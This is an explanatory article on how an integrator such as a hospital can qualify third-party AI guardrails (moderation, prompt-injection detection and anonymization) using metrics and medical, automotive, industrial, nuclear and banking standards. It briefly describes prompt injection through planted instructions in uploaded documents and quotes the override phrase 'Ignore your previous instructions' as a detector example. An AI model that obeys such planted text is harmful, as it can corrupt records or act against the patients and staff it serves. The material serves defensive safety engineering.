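# Qualifying third-party guardrail components for safety-critical AI systems

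## What a bought-in guardrail is and what it means to qualify one

A guardrail component is software that screens or alters an AI system's inputs or outputs to prevent harm. It might flag messages about suicide, look for hidden instructions in an uploaded file, or remove names and addresses from text. Developers of AI systems often buy or download such software instead of writing it. The supplier makes or hosts the component. The integrator builds it into its own AI system and offers or operates that system.

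Where a failure can hurt someone, the integrator needs grounds for relying on software it did not write. Qualifying a component means showing, with recorded evidence, that a particular version of it is fit for a particular use. Makers of medical devices have long had to do this for operating systems and other general-purpose software. Guardrail components are harder to qualify because most are classifiers trained on examples. These classifiers make mistakes even when nothing is broken, so the integrator has to find out how often they err and on which inputs.

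Suppose a hospital's AI assistant handles 100,000 patient messages a month, and in 200 of them the patient discloses a risk of self-harm. The hospital has bought three components: a moderation service that flags these disclosures for staff, an injection detector that screens documents patients upload, and an anonymizer that removes identifying details from transcripts before an outside firm analyses them. The hospital is invented and its numbers are round, but the products below are real.

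### One message, three components

Suppose a patient writes: "Since the operation I can't see the point of going on. I attach the letter from my old clinic. Ruth Keller, born 12 March 1961."

The text goes first to the moderation classifier. OpenAI's hosted classifier takes text or an image and returns a yes-or-no flag, plus a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. One category, self-harm/intent, covers writers who say that they are harming themselves or intend to. To use these scores, the hospital must set an operating threshold, the score above which its system treats an item as flagged. If the message scores 0.62 for self-harm/intent, a threshold of 0.5 sends it to the front of a nurse's queue, while a threshold of 0.7 leaves it among the requests for repeat prescriptions. OpenAI tells its customers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic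 decisions to block. The right threshold can be far from 0.5. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) set theirs at 0.01 for a crisis detector they had built for an American mental-health provider.

The attached letter needs a different check. The assistant's language model will read it, and language models do not reliably distinguish text they should summarise from instructions they should follow. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a document, a form of prompt injection. In Microsoft's example, a document contains an instruction to announce a security breach on the company blog. Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, returns only true or false, so the hospital has no threshold to adjust. It can choose whether a detection blocks the request or only adds a note to the result. Meta's *Llama Prompt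 Guard 2* produces a score. In Meta's demonstration, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a line beginning "Ignore your previous instructions" scores 1.000, but these are about the easiest cases to classify. The model reads at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so the hospital would have to split a long letter into pieces and scan each one.

Later the conversation goes into the batch of transcripts for the outside firm. Here the component might be Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI (2026) released in April. It marks text in eight categories, including private names, addresses and dates, and the surrounding software decides whether to mask, remove or replace it. The integrator can make the filter catch more or mask less by adjusting the step that joins labelled words into longer stretches, since there is no single score on which to set a threshold. Ruth Keller's name and date of birth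 should come out as placeholders. Her operation and old clinic may well stay in, because OpenAI trained the model to keep context that is not strongly linked to a person, and someone who knows her might be able to identify her from those details alone. OpenAI states that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool", and the same is true of most products sold as anonymization tools.

### Forms of supply

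How a component reaches the hospital determines how much of it the hospital controls.

With a hosted service, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the hospital sends each message to the supplier's machines and gets back a result. The hospital sets the threshold and decides what happens when a message is flagged, but it never holds the model. OpenAI plans to upgrade the model continuously, so a threshold chosen in March may flag different messages by June.

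Other filters come bundled with the platform that supplies the language model. Microsoft applies such filters to nearly all the models it sells through its Foundry platform. Customers choose the severity at which a filter reacts, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch one off. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described the problems this caused for a company making dictation software for psychiatrists. The self-harm filter kept blocking clinical notes with phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied", even after the company had loosened the settings as far as it could and asked for an exemption. A Microsoft moderator replied that customers cannot disable the core moderation at runtime, but that Microsoft grants narrow exceptions for controlled clinical settings. This is one customer's account, but the moderator agreed that the filter can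 misread such notes. The hospital would have the same problem when its assistant had to summarise a psychiatric record.

The boundary between bundled and hosted guardrails is not sharp. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Bedrock Guardrails, which filters content, detects prompt attacks and removes personal data. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), customers can also call it on any text without running one of the platform's language models. An integrator who does that has in effect bought a hosted service.

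Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Privacy Filter are supplied as downloadable weights, so the integrator gets the trained model itself. The hospital can run them on its own computers, which keeps patients' text in the building, and each model stays the same until someone at the hospital replaces it. The hospital can also fine-tune the model (train it further on its own examples), as Meta recommends. This may improve it a good deal, but the supplier's published test results no longer apply to the new model.

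A code library gives the integrator the most control and the most work. Microsoft's *Presidio* has one module that finds personal data and another that replaces it, and the integrator decides what to look for and what to replace it with. Presidio can also call outside detection models, and the hospital then has a second component to account for. Microsoft warns that Presidio is not guaranteed to find all sensitive information.

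### Catches, misses and false alarms

Assume that the hospital's moderation service, at the threshold it has chosen, behaves like this over a month:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient discloses a risk of self-harm | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless message | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,178 | 98,822 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful or sensitive items that the component catches, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the component wrongly flags, here 998 of 99,800, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful or sensitive, here 180 of 1,178, or about 15%.

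So staff open about 39 flagged messages a day, six of them from patients at risk. Most flags are false even with a false positive rate of 1%, because the service receives nearly five hundred harmless messages for every disclosure. Precision therefore depends on how common disclosures are as well as on the classifier, while recall and the false positive rate carry over to a new setting only if the messages there are similar.

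Published figures can mislead badly on this point. The developers of a health chatbot, in *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations*, report a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83 for its crisis detector. Their test set held 178 items, and 104 of them were crises. The figures imply about two false alarms among the 74 harmless items, or 2.7%. At that rate the hospital would get some 2,700 false alarms a month against 165 true ones, and precision would fall from 98% to about 6%. (Two errors in 74 is of course a thin basis for any rate.)

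Results on real traffic can be better. Swaminathan and colleagues ran their detector over 102,471 patient messages in October 2022, about the volume of the invented hospital. Roughly 0.55% were true crises, which included domestic violence and threats to others. The detector had a recall of about 97.5% and a precision of 66%. Precision was higher partly because crises were nearly three times as common as in the hospital's mail, but mostly because the detector wrongly flagged only roughly 0.3% of the month's harmless messages. Swaminathan and colleagues report a specificity of 97%, which is equivalent to a false positive rate of 3% (specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate). That rate is higher because it covers only the 9,795 messages that had already passed a keyword filter. Anyone comparing two products has to check which messages each rate covers.

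The hospital can see the false alarms because a nurse opens each one. The 20 missed disclosures look like any other unflagged message, so the hospital can count them only if someone reads messages the service let through.

The more disclosures a test contains, the more tightly a result with no misses bounds the guardrail's true miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives m ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if there are no misses in n independent trials, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It is familiar from medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it, for samples above 30, as a way to bound the risk of a side effect that no trial participant has suffered.

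For the hospital, 300 disclosures without a miss would put the miss rate below 1%. A demonstration with ten disclosures would show almost nothing, because a service that misses one in ten still has a 35% chance of catching all ten. If two in every thousand messages contain a disclosure, someone would have to read about 150,000 messages to find 300. The trials must also be independent, so thirty rewordings of one sentence don't count as thirty trials. The rule works for subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug safety, but n is then the number of disclosures in the subgroup. If 40 of the 300 disclosures are in Spanish, the test shows only that the miss rate in Spanish is below about 7.5%.

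### This version, this use

A guardrail that performs well in general can be unfit for a particular job. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested existing guardrails on harmful requests phrased in medical, financial and legal jargon, and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's moderation service scored 79 on OpenAI's own benchmark but 1 on the medical requests. Microsoft's fell from 81 to 22. The drop is not universal, since WildGuard, a downloadable model, averaged 84 on general benchmarks and scored 81 on the medical requests. Language models wrote most of the specialised test items, and a model that Choi and colleagues had trained for the purpose scored highest.

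These results don't predict how either service would do on patients' disclosures, which are a different kind of text. The very low score may largely be because none of OpenAI's thirteen categories covers requests for dangerous medical advice, whereas three cover self-harm. That is a reason to qualify a service for a specific use. The hospital needs to know whether this version catches at least nine in ten of its patients' disclosures, with a number of false alarms its nurses can handle, which it can't learn from a general judgment of whether the service is good.

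A certificate records that an outside body has checked a supplier, process or product against a published standard, without knowing how the hospital intends to use what it buys. Microsoft advertises more than 100 compliance certifications on the page where it sells its content-safety service. On the same page, it lists the eight languages in which it has trained and tested the models, says that quality may vary in others, and tells customers that "in all cases" they should do their own testing for their application. Polish is not one of the eight, so that list is more useful than the certifications to a hospital with many Polish-speaking patients.

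The integrator is responsible for that testing. The usual statement of this principle is in *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for device makers who build in generally available software. The agency writes that a manufacturer who does so "generally gives up software life cycle control", because someone else designs, corrects, changes and eventually stops supporting the software. The manufacturer "still bears the responsibility for the continued safe and effective performance" of the device. The guidance is not binding, and a messaging assistant may not count as a medical device, but the hospital is in the same position. Someone else trained the classifier, and the hospital decided to put it between a patient and a nurse.

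The FDA also recommends that test plans include the exact title and version of the software, and that a manufacturer who allows several versions validate the device with each. A hospital that downloads a model can do this by keeping the file. This is harder with OpenAI's hosted service because the model's name, omni-moderation-latest, doesn't identify a version.

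## Setting out what the component must do and how much depends on it

The hospital has to write down what it needs from the moderation service before it can judge whether a version is fit for use. It should start from the harm it wants to prevent, because a list of product features won't show which failures would hurt a patient.

### From the harm to a number

The harm is that a patient injures or kills themselves when staff could have stepped in. Makers of medical devices distinguish a harm from the hazardous situation that comes before it. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Amendment 1* (2015) to the medical software standard IEC 62304 defines a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The hazardous situation for the hospital is a disclosure that no member of staff has read.

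A patient who would once have phoned the ward might write to the assistant instead. The moderation service scores the message below the threshold, so the assistant handles it as a routine request. No nurse opens it for two days, and by then the patient has taken an overdose.

Other protections might break this sequence. A notice above the message box gives a crisis number, the assistant's own language model may recognise the distress and offer the same number, and a nurse eventually works through the ordinary queue. Each counts only as far as it works on messages that the moderation service has missed. The notice has already failed with a patient who wrote anyway, nobody has measured how the language model responds to these messages, and the ordinary queue is too slow. Until the hospital has better evidence, it should not count any of them as protection.

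The service must therefore put every disclosure it can into the nurse's urgent queue. The nurse judges how urgent the case is and answers the patient, so the service doesn't have to do either. The requirement also assumes that the queue is staffed, including on Sundays, because a flag that nobody opens is no better than a missed disclosure.

Suppose the responsible clinicians decide that they can accept at most 4 unflagged disclosures a month out of 200. If r is the recall, then 200 × (1 − r) ≤ 4, so r must be at least 98%. The service in the earlier table, with a recall of 90%, misses 20 a month, which is five times the limit. Engineers of industrial protection systems reason the same way. They estimate the risk without the protective function, compare it with the risk they can tolerate, and require the function to reduce the risk by at least the difference. The limit of 4 is a clinical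 judgment, and the hospital should record who made it and why.

It should also record whether 4 is an average or a ceiling. If the true recall is 98% and misses are independent, the service will still miss five or more disclosures in about 37% of months. Keeping misses to 4 or fewer in 95% of months would require a recall of about 99%. The hospital treats 4 as an average and keeps the target of 98%. If disclosures rose to 300 a month, the target would have to rise to 98.7% to keep the same average.

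Another layer of protection lowers the recall the service needs. If that layer catches a share c of the disclosures the service misses, the condition becomes 200 × (1 − r) × (1 − c) ≤ 4. With c at one half, the required recall falls to 96%, because the service can miss 8 disclosures and the other layer will catch 4 of them. The current service has 90% recall, so the other layer would have to catch at least 16 of its 20 misses.

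The hospital has to measure c on messages that the service missed. A layer that catches half of all disclosures may catch very few of the ones the service misses, because both tend to miss indirect wording (a common-cause failure). If c is 10% and the service has 96% recall, about 7 disclosures a month go unflagged.

### Grading the consequence of failure

The hospital also has to decide how much evidence it needs that a service meets the 98% target. Regulated industries generally decide this by grading the consequences of a software failure and demanding more rigour for worse ones.

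IEC 62304 has three safety classes. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, explains that class A software cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, class B software could lead to an injury that isn't serious, and class C software could lead to serious injury or death. For class A, the manufacturer documents little more than requirements, system tests and release. Class B adds the architecture and further verification, and class C adds the detailed design. A manufacturer that skips the classification has to treat all its software as class C.

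The hospital's assistant starts in class C however good the moderation service is. Under the standard, manufacturers must treat a software failure as certain, though the Johner Institute points out that this applies only when choosing the class. Only a control outside the software can lower the class, such as a second independent system on its own hardware or a person who checks the output before anyone acts on it. A second filter inside the assistant would reduce the risk but not the class. The nurse who opens flagged messages doesn't lower the class either, since she never sees the ones the service missed. A nurse who promptly read every message might, but then the hospital would have little need for the service. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the next edition will merge classes B and C, but the Johner Institute thinks it may not appear until 2029.

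The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets two documentation levels. Enhanced applies where a failure or flaw could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, and Basic applies otherwise. "Probable" excludes only purely hypothetical risks. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2023), staff placed a forehead thermometer at Basic and a hospital ventilator at Enhanced. The assistant would also be Enhanced, because an unread disclosure can end in death.

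Manufacturers choose the FDA level before they account for any risk controls, so even having a nurse read every message would not lower the assistant's level to Basic. The same product can therefore rank differently under the two schemes. The FDA also expects manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse. Some patients will write to the assistant in an emergency despite the notice, so the hospital can't dismiss that case as improper use.

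The general industrial standard IEC 61508 sets failure limits for four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs tabulates two sets of these limits. If a protective function faces at most one demand a year, SIL 1 allows it to fail on up to one demand in ten. If demands are more frequent, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

The hospital's service faces 200 demands a month, so a 2% miss rate means 4 misses a month, or one about every 180 hours. That is about 550 times the rate SIL 1 allows, yet a supplier could look up 2% in the first set and claim SIL 1. To meet SIL 1, the service could miss only one disclosure in roughly 27,000. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 82,000 disclosures without a miss to show this, which is 34 years of its mail.

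That comparison is somewhat harsh. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification for control systems, defines a demand as an event in which harm would occur if the safety function did nothing. Most unread disclosures would not end in harm, but if even one in a hundred did, the service would still fail about five times too often for SIL 1. The specification also notes that its concept of failure doesn't apply to software-only items, and a classifier that misses an oddly worded message isn't broken in the way a jammed valve is. A SIL is probably the wrong measure for a moderation service, and a supplier that quotes one should have to explain which figures it used.

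Banks grade their models by materiality. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US regulators issued in April 2026, bases a model's materiality on its exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on its output) and its purpose. Highly material models warrant more rigorous oversight, while a bank may simply list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material. The hospital's moderation service would rank high on both exposure and purpose, since it screens all 100,000 messages and is meant to protect patients. A classifier that chose which parking leaflet to attach would have low materiality, even though it handled the same messages.

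None of these schemes covers all of the hospital's risks. The FDA defines serious injury in bodily terms, so the anonymizer could expose a patient's psychiatric history without counting as a cause of serious injury, and the bank guidance is about financial loss. The injection detector's grade depends on what the assistant does with a document: a planted instruction that removed a penicillin allergy from a summary could kill someone. The hospital has to grade each component by its own worst credible outcome. (The EU's AI Act has a separate legal test for a "safety component".)

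### Whether a simpler control would do

The word "guardrail" can make a component sound more dependable than it is. *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026), by the digital agency dxw, recounts a staff debate about this. The case against the word was that a physical guardrail is tangible and fairly predictable, and that people can usually see the damage when it fails. By contrast, a disclosure that an AI guardrail misses goes unseen.

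The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a safety research group at York, made a related argument in its white paper *AI Guardrails*. The University of York's announcement, *New white paper* (2024), suggests that the idea of guardrails may be too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. Safety engineers rank controls in a hierarchy. They prefer to remove a hazard or replace its source with something less dangerous. If they can't, they use an engineered barrier, and they rely on procedures, training and warnings only for the risk that remains. A moderation service is a barrier that everyone expects to let some items through, so before buying it, the hospital should consider whether it can remove the hazard or replace its source.

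This approach may help with two of the hospital's components. If the outside firm needs only counts of common complaints, the hospital can send those, keep the transcripts, and do without an anonymizer. If the assistant can't send messages or open records while it reads an uploaded letter, a planted instruction can do much less damage, though it could still distort the summary. The approach fails for disclosures, because replacing the message box with a menu would stop staff from receiving them while the patients remained at risk.

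The hospital could also use a barrier that is easier to check. The York centre's example is a lookup table of trigger words for a triage chatbot. Conventional software testing works well on such a table because a tester can try every entry, the same message always gives the same result, and nothing changes until someone edits the list. The US bank guidance doesn't class such deterministic rules as models.

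But a table catches only the wording its writers thought of. "I can't see the point of going on" contains no obvious trigger word, and neither does "I've been saving up my tablets." Misspellings and other languages need their own entries. Broader words also catch harmless messages. The keyword filter that Swaminathan and colleagues placed before their classifier passed on nearly one message in ten, and the same rate at the hospital would send the nurses more than 300 a day.

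The table therefore can't meet the 98% requirement. It can meet a narrower one, that every message containing one of forty listed phrases reaches a nurse, and the hospital can verify that completely. The table would still guard against an outage or a faulty update of the moderation service. The hospital shouldn't assume that it catches half of the service's ordinary misses, because the explicit phrases on the list are the ones the service is least likely to miss.

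### Writing a specification that someone can test

The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software contains a list of questions that works as a skeleton for the specification. The agency asks manufacturers why the software is appropriate for this device, what design limitations they expect, which configuration they will validate, which settings users can change and what other software it connects to. For the moderation service, the answers might look like this:

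| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag messages in which the writer discloses a risk of self-harm or suicide, including indirect statements |
| Recall | At least 98% |
| False positive rate | At most 1%, or about 1,000 false alarms a month |
| Languages | English, Spanish and Polish, with separate results for each |
| Input length | Up to 8,000 characters, with no silent truncation |
| Latency | A result within 2 seconds for 99% of messages; after 10 seconds, treat as an error |
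| Availability | 99.9% of each month |
| Behaviour on error | Send the message to the urgent queue |
| Configuration | Named version, threshold and the output that counts as a flag |
| Excluded uses | Images, voice messages, uploaded documents, clinical notes, ranking cases by urgency |

A tester could show that a service fails any of these requirements, which would not be possible with "detects harmful content reliably" because it specifies nothing to measure. The service must also meet the recall and false positive limits at the same threshold, since it could otherwise achieve perfect recall by flagging every message.

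The availability line affects both missed disclosures and the nurse's workload. If the service is down 1% of the time and the assistant lets messages through unscreened, about 2 of the 200 disclosures will arrive during outages, using up half the monthly allowance of 4. Sending unscreened messages to the nurse protects those patients, but at 99% availability it adds 1,000 messages a month to a queue of about 1,200. At 99.9% availability, it would add only 100.

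Each language needs separate results because an overall figure can hide a bad one. If 10 of the 200 disclosures are in Polish, the service could miss 4 of those 10 and still meet the 98% target. A separate 98% target for Polish would be hard to verify, since by the rule of three it would take 150 Polish disclosures without a miss, or 15 months of mail. The hospital might do better to have a Polish-speaking staff member read the Polish messages.

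In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) found such gaps when they compared commercial services with a classifier they had built for the Singapore government. On one local benchmark, OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 66 in Chinese and 70 in Malay but only 7 in Tamil. Amazon's service didn't support Malay or Tamil at all. When the researchers added random typing errors and changes of case to text in the English-based local dialect, OpenAI's score fell from 64 to 52.

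The configuration line must name the output because a product may return several outputs that disagree. Tan and colleagues' classifier returns both an overall safe-or-unsafe verdict and a score for each category, and the two conflicted in nearly 5% of about 43,000 examples.

### When the supplier's category is not the hospital's hazard

Suppliers design most moderation categories to keep unwanted content off a platform or out of a model's answers. This overlaps only partly with the hospital's aim, which is to find a person in danger. A self-harm category may cover a patient's description of her brother's suicide, which a content filter has reason to catch, though she may not be disclosing any risk to herself. The same category may miss a patient who writes that he has stopped his insulin and doesn't mind what happens.

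Sometimes the supplier has no matching category. To compare the services, Tan and colleagues matched each supplier's categories to their own six types of harm. They list self-harm categories for Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta's Llama Guard, but none for Amazon or Google. Amazon's service still got a low self-harm score in their tests, presumably because its other categories pick up some of this text. A hospital that bought it because of its general "harmful content" results would be relying on incidental detection of self-harm text.

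Even a benchmark category with the right name can measure something else. In SimpleSafetyTests, one of the benchmarks that Tan and colleagues used, the self-harm items are requests for information or instructions. OpenAI's service scored 92 on these requests, but 61 on suicidal thoughts and similar expressions in the Singapore benchmark. Neither figure measures recall on patients' messages, and the first is for a different task.

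Tan and colleagues advise others to begin with a taxonomy that fits their own use. For the hospital, that means clinicians should define a disclosure, with examples of messages that count and messages that don't, before anyone reads a supplier's documentation. The hospital can then check which of the supplier's outputs, alone or combined, come closest to that definition. OpenAI's self-harm/intent score is the obvious candidate, but the hospital may also want to use its general self-harm score to catch patients who express no clear intent, although this would raise more false alarms. Whichever it chooses, testers must label each message by the clinicians' definition, because if they use the supplier's, the service could reach 98% and still miss the man who stopped his insulin.

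## How regulated industries accept software they did not write

The hospital has a specification for its moderation service, but it can't see how the supplier built the service. Makers of infusion pumps, brake controllers and reactor protection systems have the same problem with operating systems and network code, and their industries have developed several ways to accept such software. Some methods let the buyer rely largely on its own tests. Others also require someone to examine how the supplier developed the software, which is difficult if the supplier keeps its records closed, as a hospital should expect when it buys a hosted classifier.

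### Medical devices: the SOUP duties

IEC 62304's term for such a component is SOUP, software of unknown provenance. The term covers generally available software that was not developed for a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A general-purpose moderation service fits the first description.

Granlund, Mikkonen and Stirbu (2021), in *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment*, list what a manufacturer must do when it uses SOUP. It must write down what the component has to do and how well (clause 5.3.3), and what hardware and software the component needs to run (5.3.4). It must check that the device's design supports the component (5.3.6), consider how a failure of the component could create a hazardous situation (7.1.2), and check the supplier's published list of known anomalies for any that could do so (7.1.3). It must also record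 exactly which component it uses (8.1.2), have a process for upgrades and fixes (6.1), and analyse each change for its effect on safety (7.4.1 and 7.4.2). In a template for such records, *SOUP List (Software of Unknown Provenance)*, Eidel (2022) notes that class A software needs only the identification, while classes B and C also need the requirements, the failure analysis and the anomaly review. The hospital's assistant is in class C, so all of them apply.

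Manufacturers who write requirements for a third-party component need to cover only what their device relies on. According to the Johner Institute, some think they must specify and check the whole component, which is impractical for an operating system. The hospital can use the specification it already has and ignore how well the service detects hate speech.

A manufacturer can take this route even if the supplier's records are closed, because it can accept a component based on its own requirements, tests and risk analysis. The Johner Institute points out that IEC 62304 doesn't require a supplier audit, and that the safety class affects only how much the manufacturer has to document.

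That also makes it easy to follow the route badly. Eidel's sample entry is for React Native, a toolkit for building phone apps, and justifies trusting it as "Commonly used, maintained by a large organisation, sufficient test coverage". This is reasonable for a toolkit, because when it breaks, thousands of developers see an app crash and somebody reports the bug. The same reasoning would give very little basis for trusting a moderation service, because its misses go unseen.

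In a companion paper, *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021) argue that a third-party machine-learning model is SOUP whether the manufacturer links to it as a library, calls it as a service or loads it as data. Besides a bug list, they would ask the supplier for documentation that at least describes the input data, the design of the algorithm and the decisions the model outputs, in enough detail for the manufacturer to control the risks. They also suggest running any validation data from the supplier through the finished product. If the model scores much worse there than the supplier reported, the manufacturer has probably connected it wrongly.

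Suppliers have no general duty to provide any of this. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* makes the same point about open-source language models, many of which would count as SOUP, and concludes that their developers need new documentation duties. The hospital may also have to meet these requirements sooner than it expects. IEC 62304 now covers medical device software, but the Johner Institute reports that the second edition is meant to cover health software in general, which would include an assistant that isn't a medical device.

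### The FDA's six questions and its extra demand

The FDA arranges its guidance on off-the-shelf software around six questions. The hospital could answer them for a hosted moderation service roughly as follows:

| The FDA's question | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| What is it? | Supplier and product name; the version only if the supplier discloses one |
| What computer system does it need? | The hospital's own client library, network connection and text format; the supplier's hardware is unknown |
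| How will you make sure users act appropriately? | Only two named administrators can change the threshold; patients can't change anything |
| What does it do? | Scores each message and sends high scores to the nurse's urgent queue |
| How do you know it works? | Results on the hospital's own labelled messages |
| How will you keep track of it? | Log every version the supplier reports; no copy to store |

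The FDA's guidance still includes some detailed prompts from 1999, when the agency first issued it, such as how the manufacturer will stop people running word processors and games on the device. David Giese, a partner at the medical-device consultancy Innolitics, says many of these prompts no longer make sense for modern software packages, but he treats cloud services as off-the-shelf software and says that FDA reviewers do too. He reproduces a reviewer's questions about a real submission that used Amazon's cloud. The reviewer asked whether the manufacturer would promptly detect an update to the platform, how it would check for harm to the device, and what it would do if it found any. So a manufacturer can use a service that changes without its permission if it can show that it would detect the changes.

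At the Enhanced level, where the hospital's assistant belongs, the FDA recommends further evidence. The manufacturer should provide assurance that the supplier's development methods are appropriate and sufficient for this use, for example by reviewing the supplier's design and development documents. It should also show how it will keep the software working if the supplier changes it or stops supporting it. The Johner Institute thinks many off-the-shelf products can't meet these recommendations. It notes that the FDA used to refer to an audit of the supplier and now refers to a review, but says it isn't clear whether the agency meant to relax the recommendation.

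The guidance says that use of the software "may not be appropriate" if the manufacturer can't get that assurance and the remaining risk is also unacceptable after all risk controls. Both conditions have to hold, so closed records alone don't rule a component out. The hospital's service has 90% recall, well short of the target, and the hospital has no development records to offset that. It shouldn't use the service as it stands. If the same supplier had a version that reached 98% on the hospital's own messages, but still withheld its records, the remaining risk would be within the clinicians' limit and the hospital could make a case for using it.

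A supplier can also put confidential details of development and validation in a device master file at the FDA. The agency can consult the file when it reviews a customer's product, but neither the customer nor its competitors see the contents. This helps only a customer that is applying to the FDA, which a hospital running its own assistant may never do. It also doesn't help the customer understand why the model makes its mistakes.

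### Road vehicles: qualification, assumptions and grading

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a series of standards for the safety of vehicle electronics. Part 8 (ISO, 2018) has a clause on qualifying software components. The integrator needs a specification of the component, including its behaviour in abnormal conditions and its known errors. The integrator then needs evidence that the component meets the specification and suits the intended use. The qualification is valid only while the implementation stays unchanged.

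A supplier can instead develop a component without having the carmaker's safety goals or system design. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier makes justified assumptions about both, derives its safety requirements from those assumptions and builds the component to meet them. It hands over the component with a list of assumptions of use, which might cover timing or the integrity level that the carmaker will assign. The integrator then has to check that each assumption is true of its own vehicle.

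The integrator still has to test a component developed in this way. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes network software that HCC Embedded built as separate modules, each with its own full cycle of requirements, design and tests. A customer picks modules and tailors them to its vehicle, which brings new requirements and assumptions that need a new set of tests.

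Guardrail suppliers could use this idea without adopting ISO 26262. A moderation service's list of assumptions might state that messages are in English or Spanish and under 2,000 characters, and that a person reads each flagged message within an hour. The hospital would see at once that its Polish patients fall outside the language assumption and that its 8,000-character limit exceeds the assumed length. Microsoft's list of the eight languages in which it trained and tested its models already works like one such assumption.

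Much of the software in cars was written without ISO 26262 in mind. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024) sets out a newer scheme for such software. The integrator grades the software on uncertainty about its development process, which makes hidden faults more likely, and on its complexity, which makes them harder to find. The grade determines whether the integrator can use the qualification clause in part 8 of ISO 26262 or must plan additional safety work, and an organisation can set a limit beyond which it won't use the software. The integrator must also show that unused functions can't interfere with safety.

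Eclipse S-CORE's *Component Classification Guideline* sets out a scoring system for components of an open-source vehicle software platform. Assessors score a component from 1 to 3 on process and on complexity. The process score depends on whether the component has enforced coding rules, documented requirements, design specifications and passing tests. For Rust programs, signs of low complexity include fewer than 1,000 lines of code and test coverage above 90%. Of the nine possible combinations, two qualify the component directly, six require extra work, and one, a 3 on both criteria, rules it out. The guideline is unfinished, and some measures are still marked as to be decided.

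Meta's injection detector, Llama Prompt Guard 2, shows where such a scheme goes wrong. A line count would understate its complexity, because a few dozen lines of code are enough to run it, but its behaviour depends on tens of millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as instructions. ISO defines complexity as the degree to which software is difficult to understand and verify, so the model deserves a 3. If the hospital also couldn't accept or fill the gaps in Meta's development records, the model would get another 3 and be rejected.

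I would be wary of that result too.

### Industrial control and nuclear power

IEC 61508 offers three routes for reusing existing software in a safety function:

- **Route 1S, compliant development.** The developer followed the standard's own requirements for avoiding and controlling faults when it wrote the software.
- **Route 2S, proven in use.** Records of past operation, in the same configuration and under similar conditions, show that the software is dependable enough.
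- **Route 3S, assessment of non-compliant development.** Someone assembles the missing evidence afterwards. This includes requirements for the new use, documented review and testing of all parts of the design and code, an analysis of credible failures, and proof that unneeded functions do no harm.

Whichever route it takes, the software also needs a safety manual precise enough for an assessor to judge a safety function that depends on the software.

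None of these routes suits the hospital's moderation service. The first requires the supplier to have followed the standard from the beginning. The second requires records of misses, which hardly anyone collects for a moderation service. Route 3S is meant for software with an unsuitable history, but it requires access to the design and code. Downloading the weights doesn't solve this, because assessors can review code line by line but have no comparable way to review learned parameters.

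US nuclear plants have a procedure called commercial-grade dedication for using an ordinary commercial product in a safety role. Federal rules define it as an acceptance process that gives reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function, so that the plant can treat it as equivalent to one made under a nuclear quality programme. Engineers begin with the safety function and work out the item's critical characteristics, the properties that they must verify to have that assurance. They then choose how to verify each one. The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, set out four methods:

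1. The buyer tests and inspects the item itself.
2. The buyer surveys the supplier's quality controls.
3. The buyer watches or checks the work at the supplier's premises.
4. The buyer relies on an acceptable record of past performance by the supplier or item.

The buyer often has to combine methods. For digital equipment, the institute's guidance adds dependability as a third kind of characteristic, alongside physical and performance characteristics. Testing the finished product rarely establishes dependability, so the buyer usually also has to examine how the supplier developed the software. A specialist firm can dedicate an item on behalf of a plant, but whoever dedicates it is responsible for the result, including the duty to evaluate and report defects.

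This is the most useful pattern for a guardrail, because it requires the hospital to check each critical characteristic separately. For the moderation service, these include its recall on disclosures, false positive rate, response time, behaviour on errors and the identity of the model behind it. The hospital can test the first four without the supplier's help, but only the supplier can confirm which model the service uses. If the supplier won't, the hospital can't establish this through more testing.

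### Banking: validating a vendor's model

Banks have the experience closest to qualifying guardrails, because they have long bought statistical models that make errors even when they work as designed. In April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7, the letter that had set their expectations since 2011, with new guidance that the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

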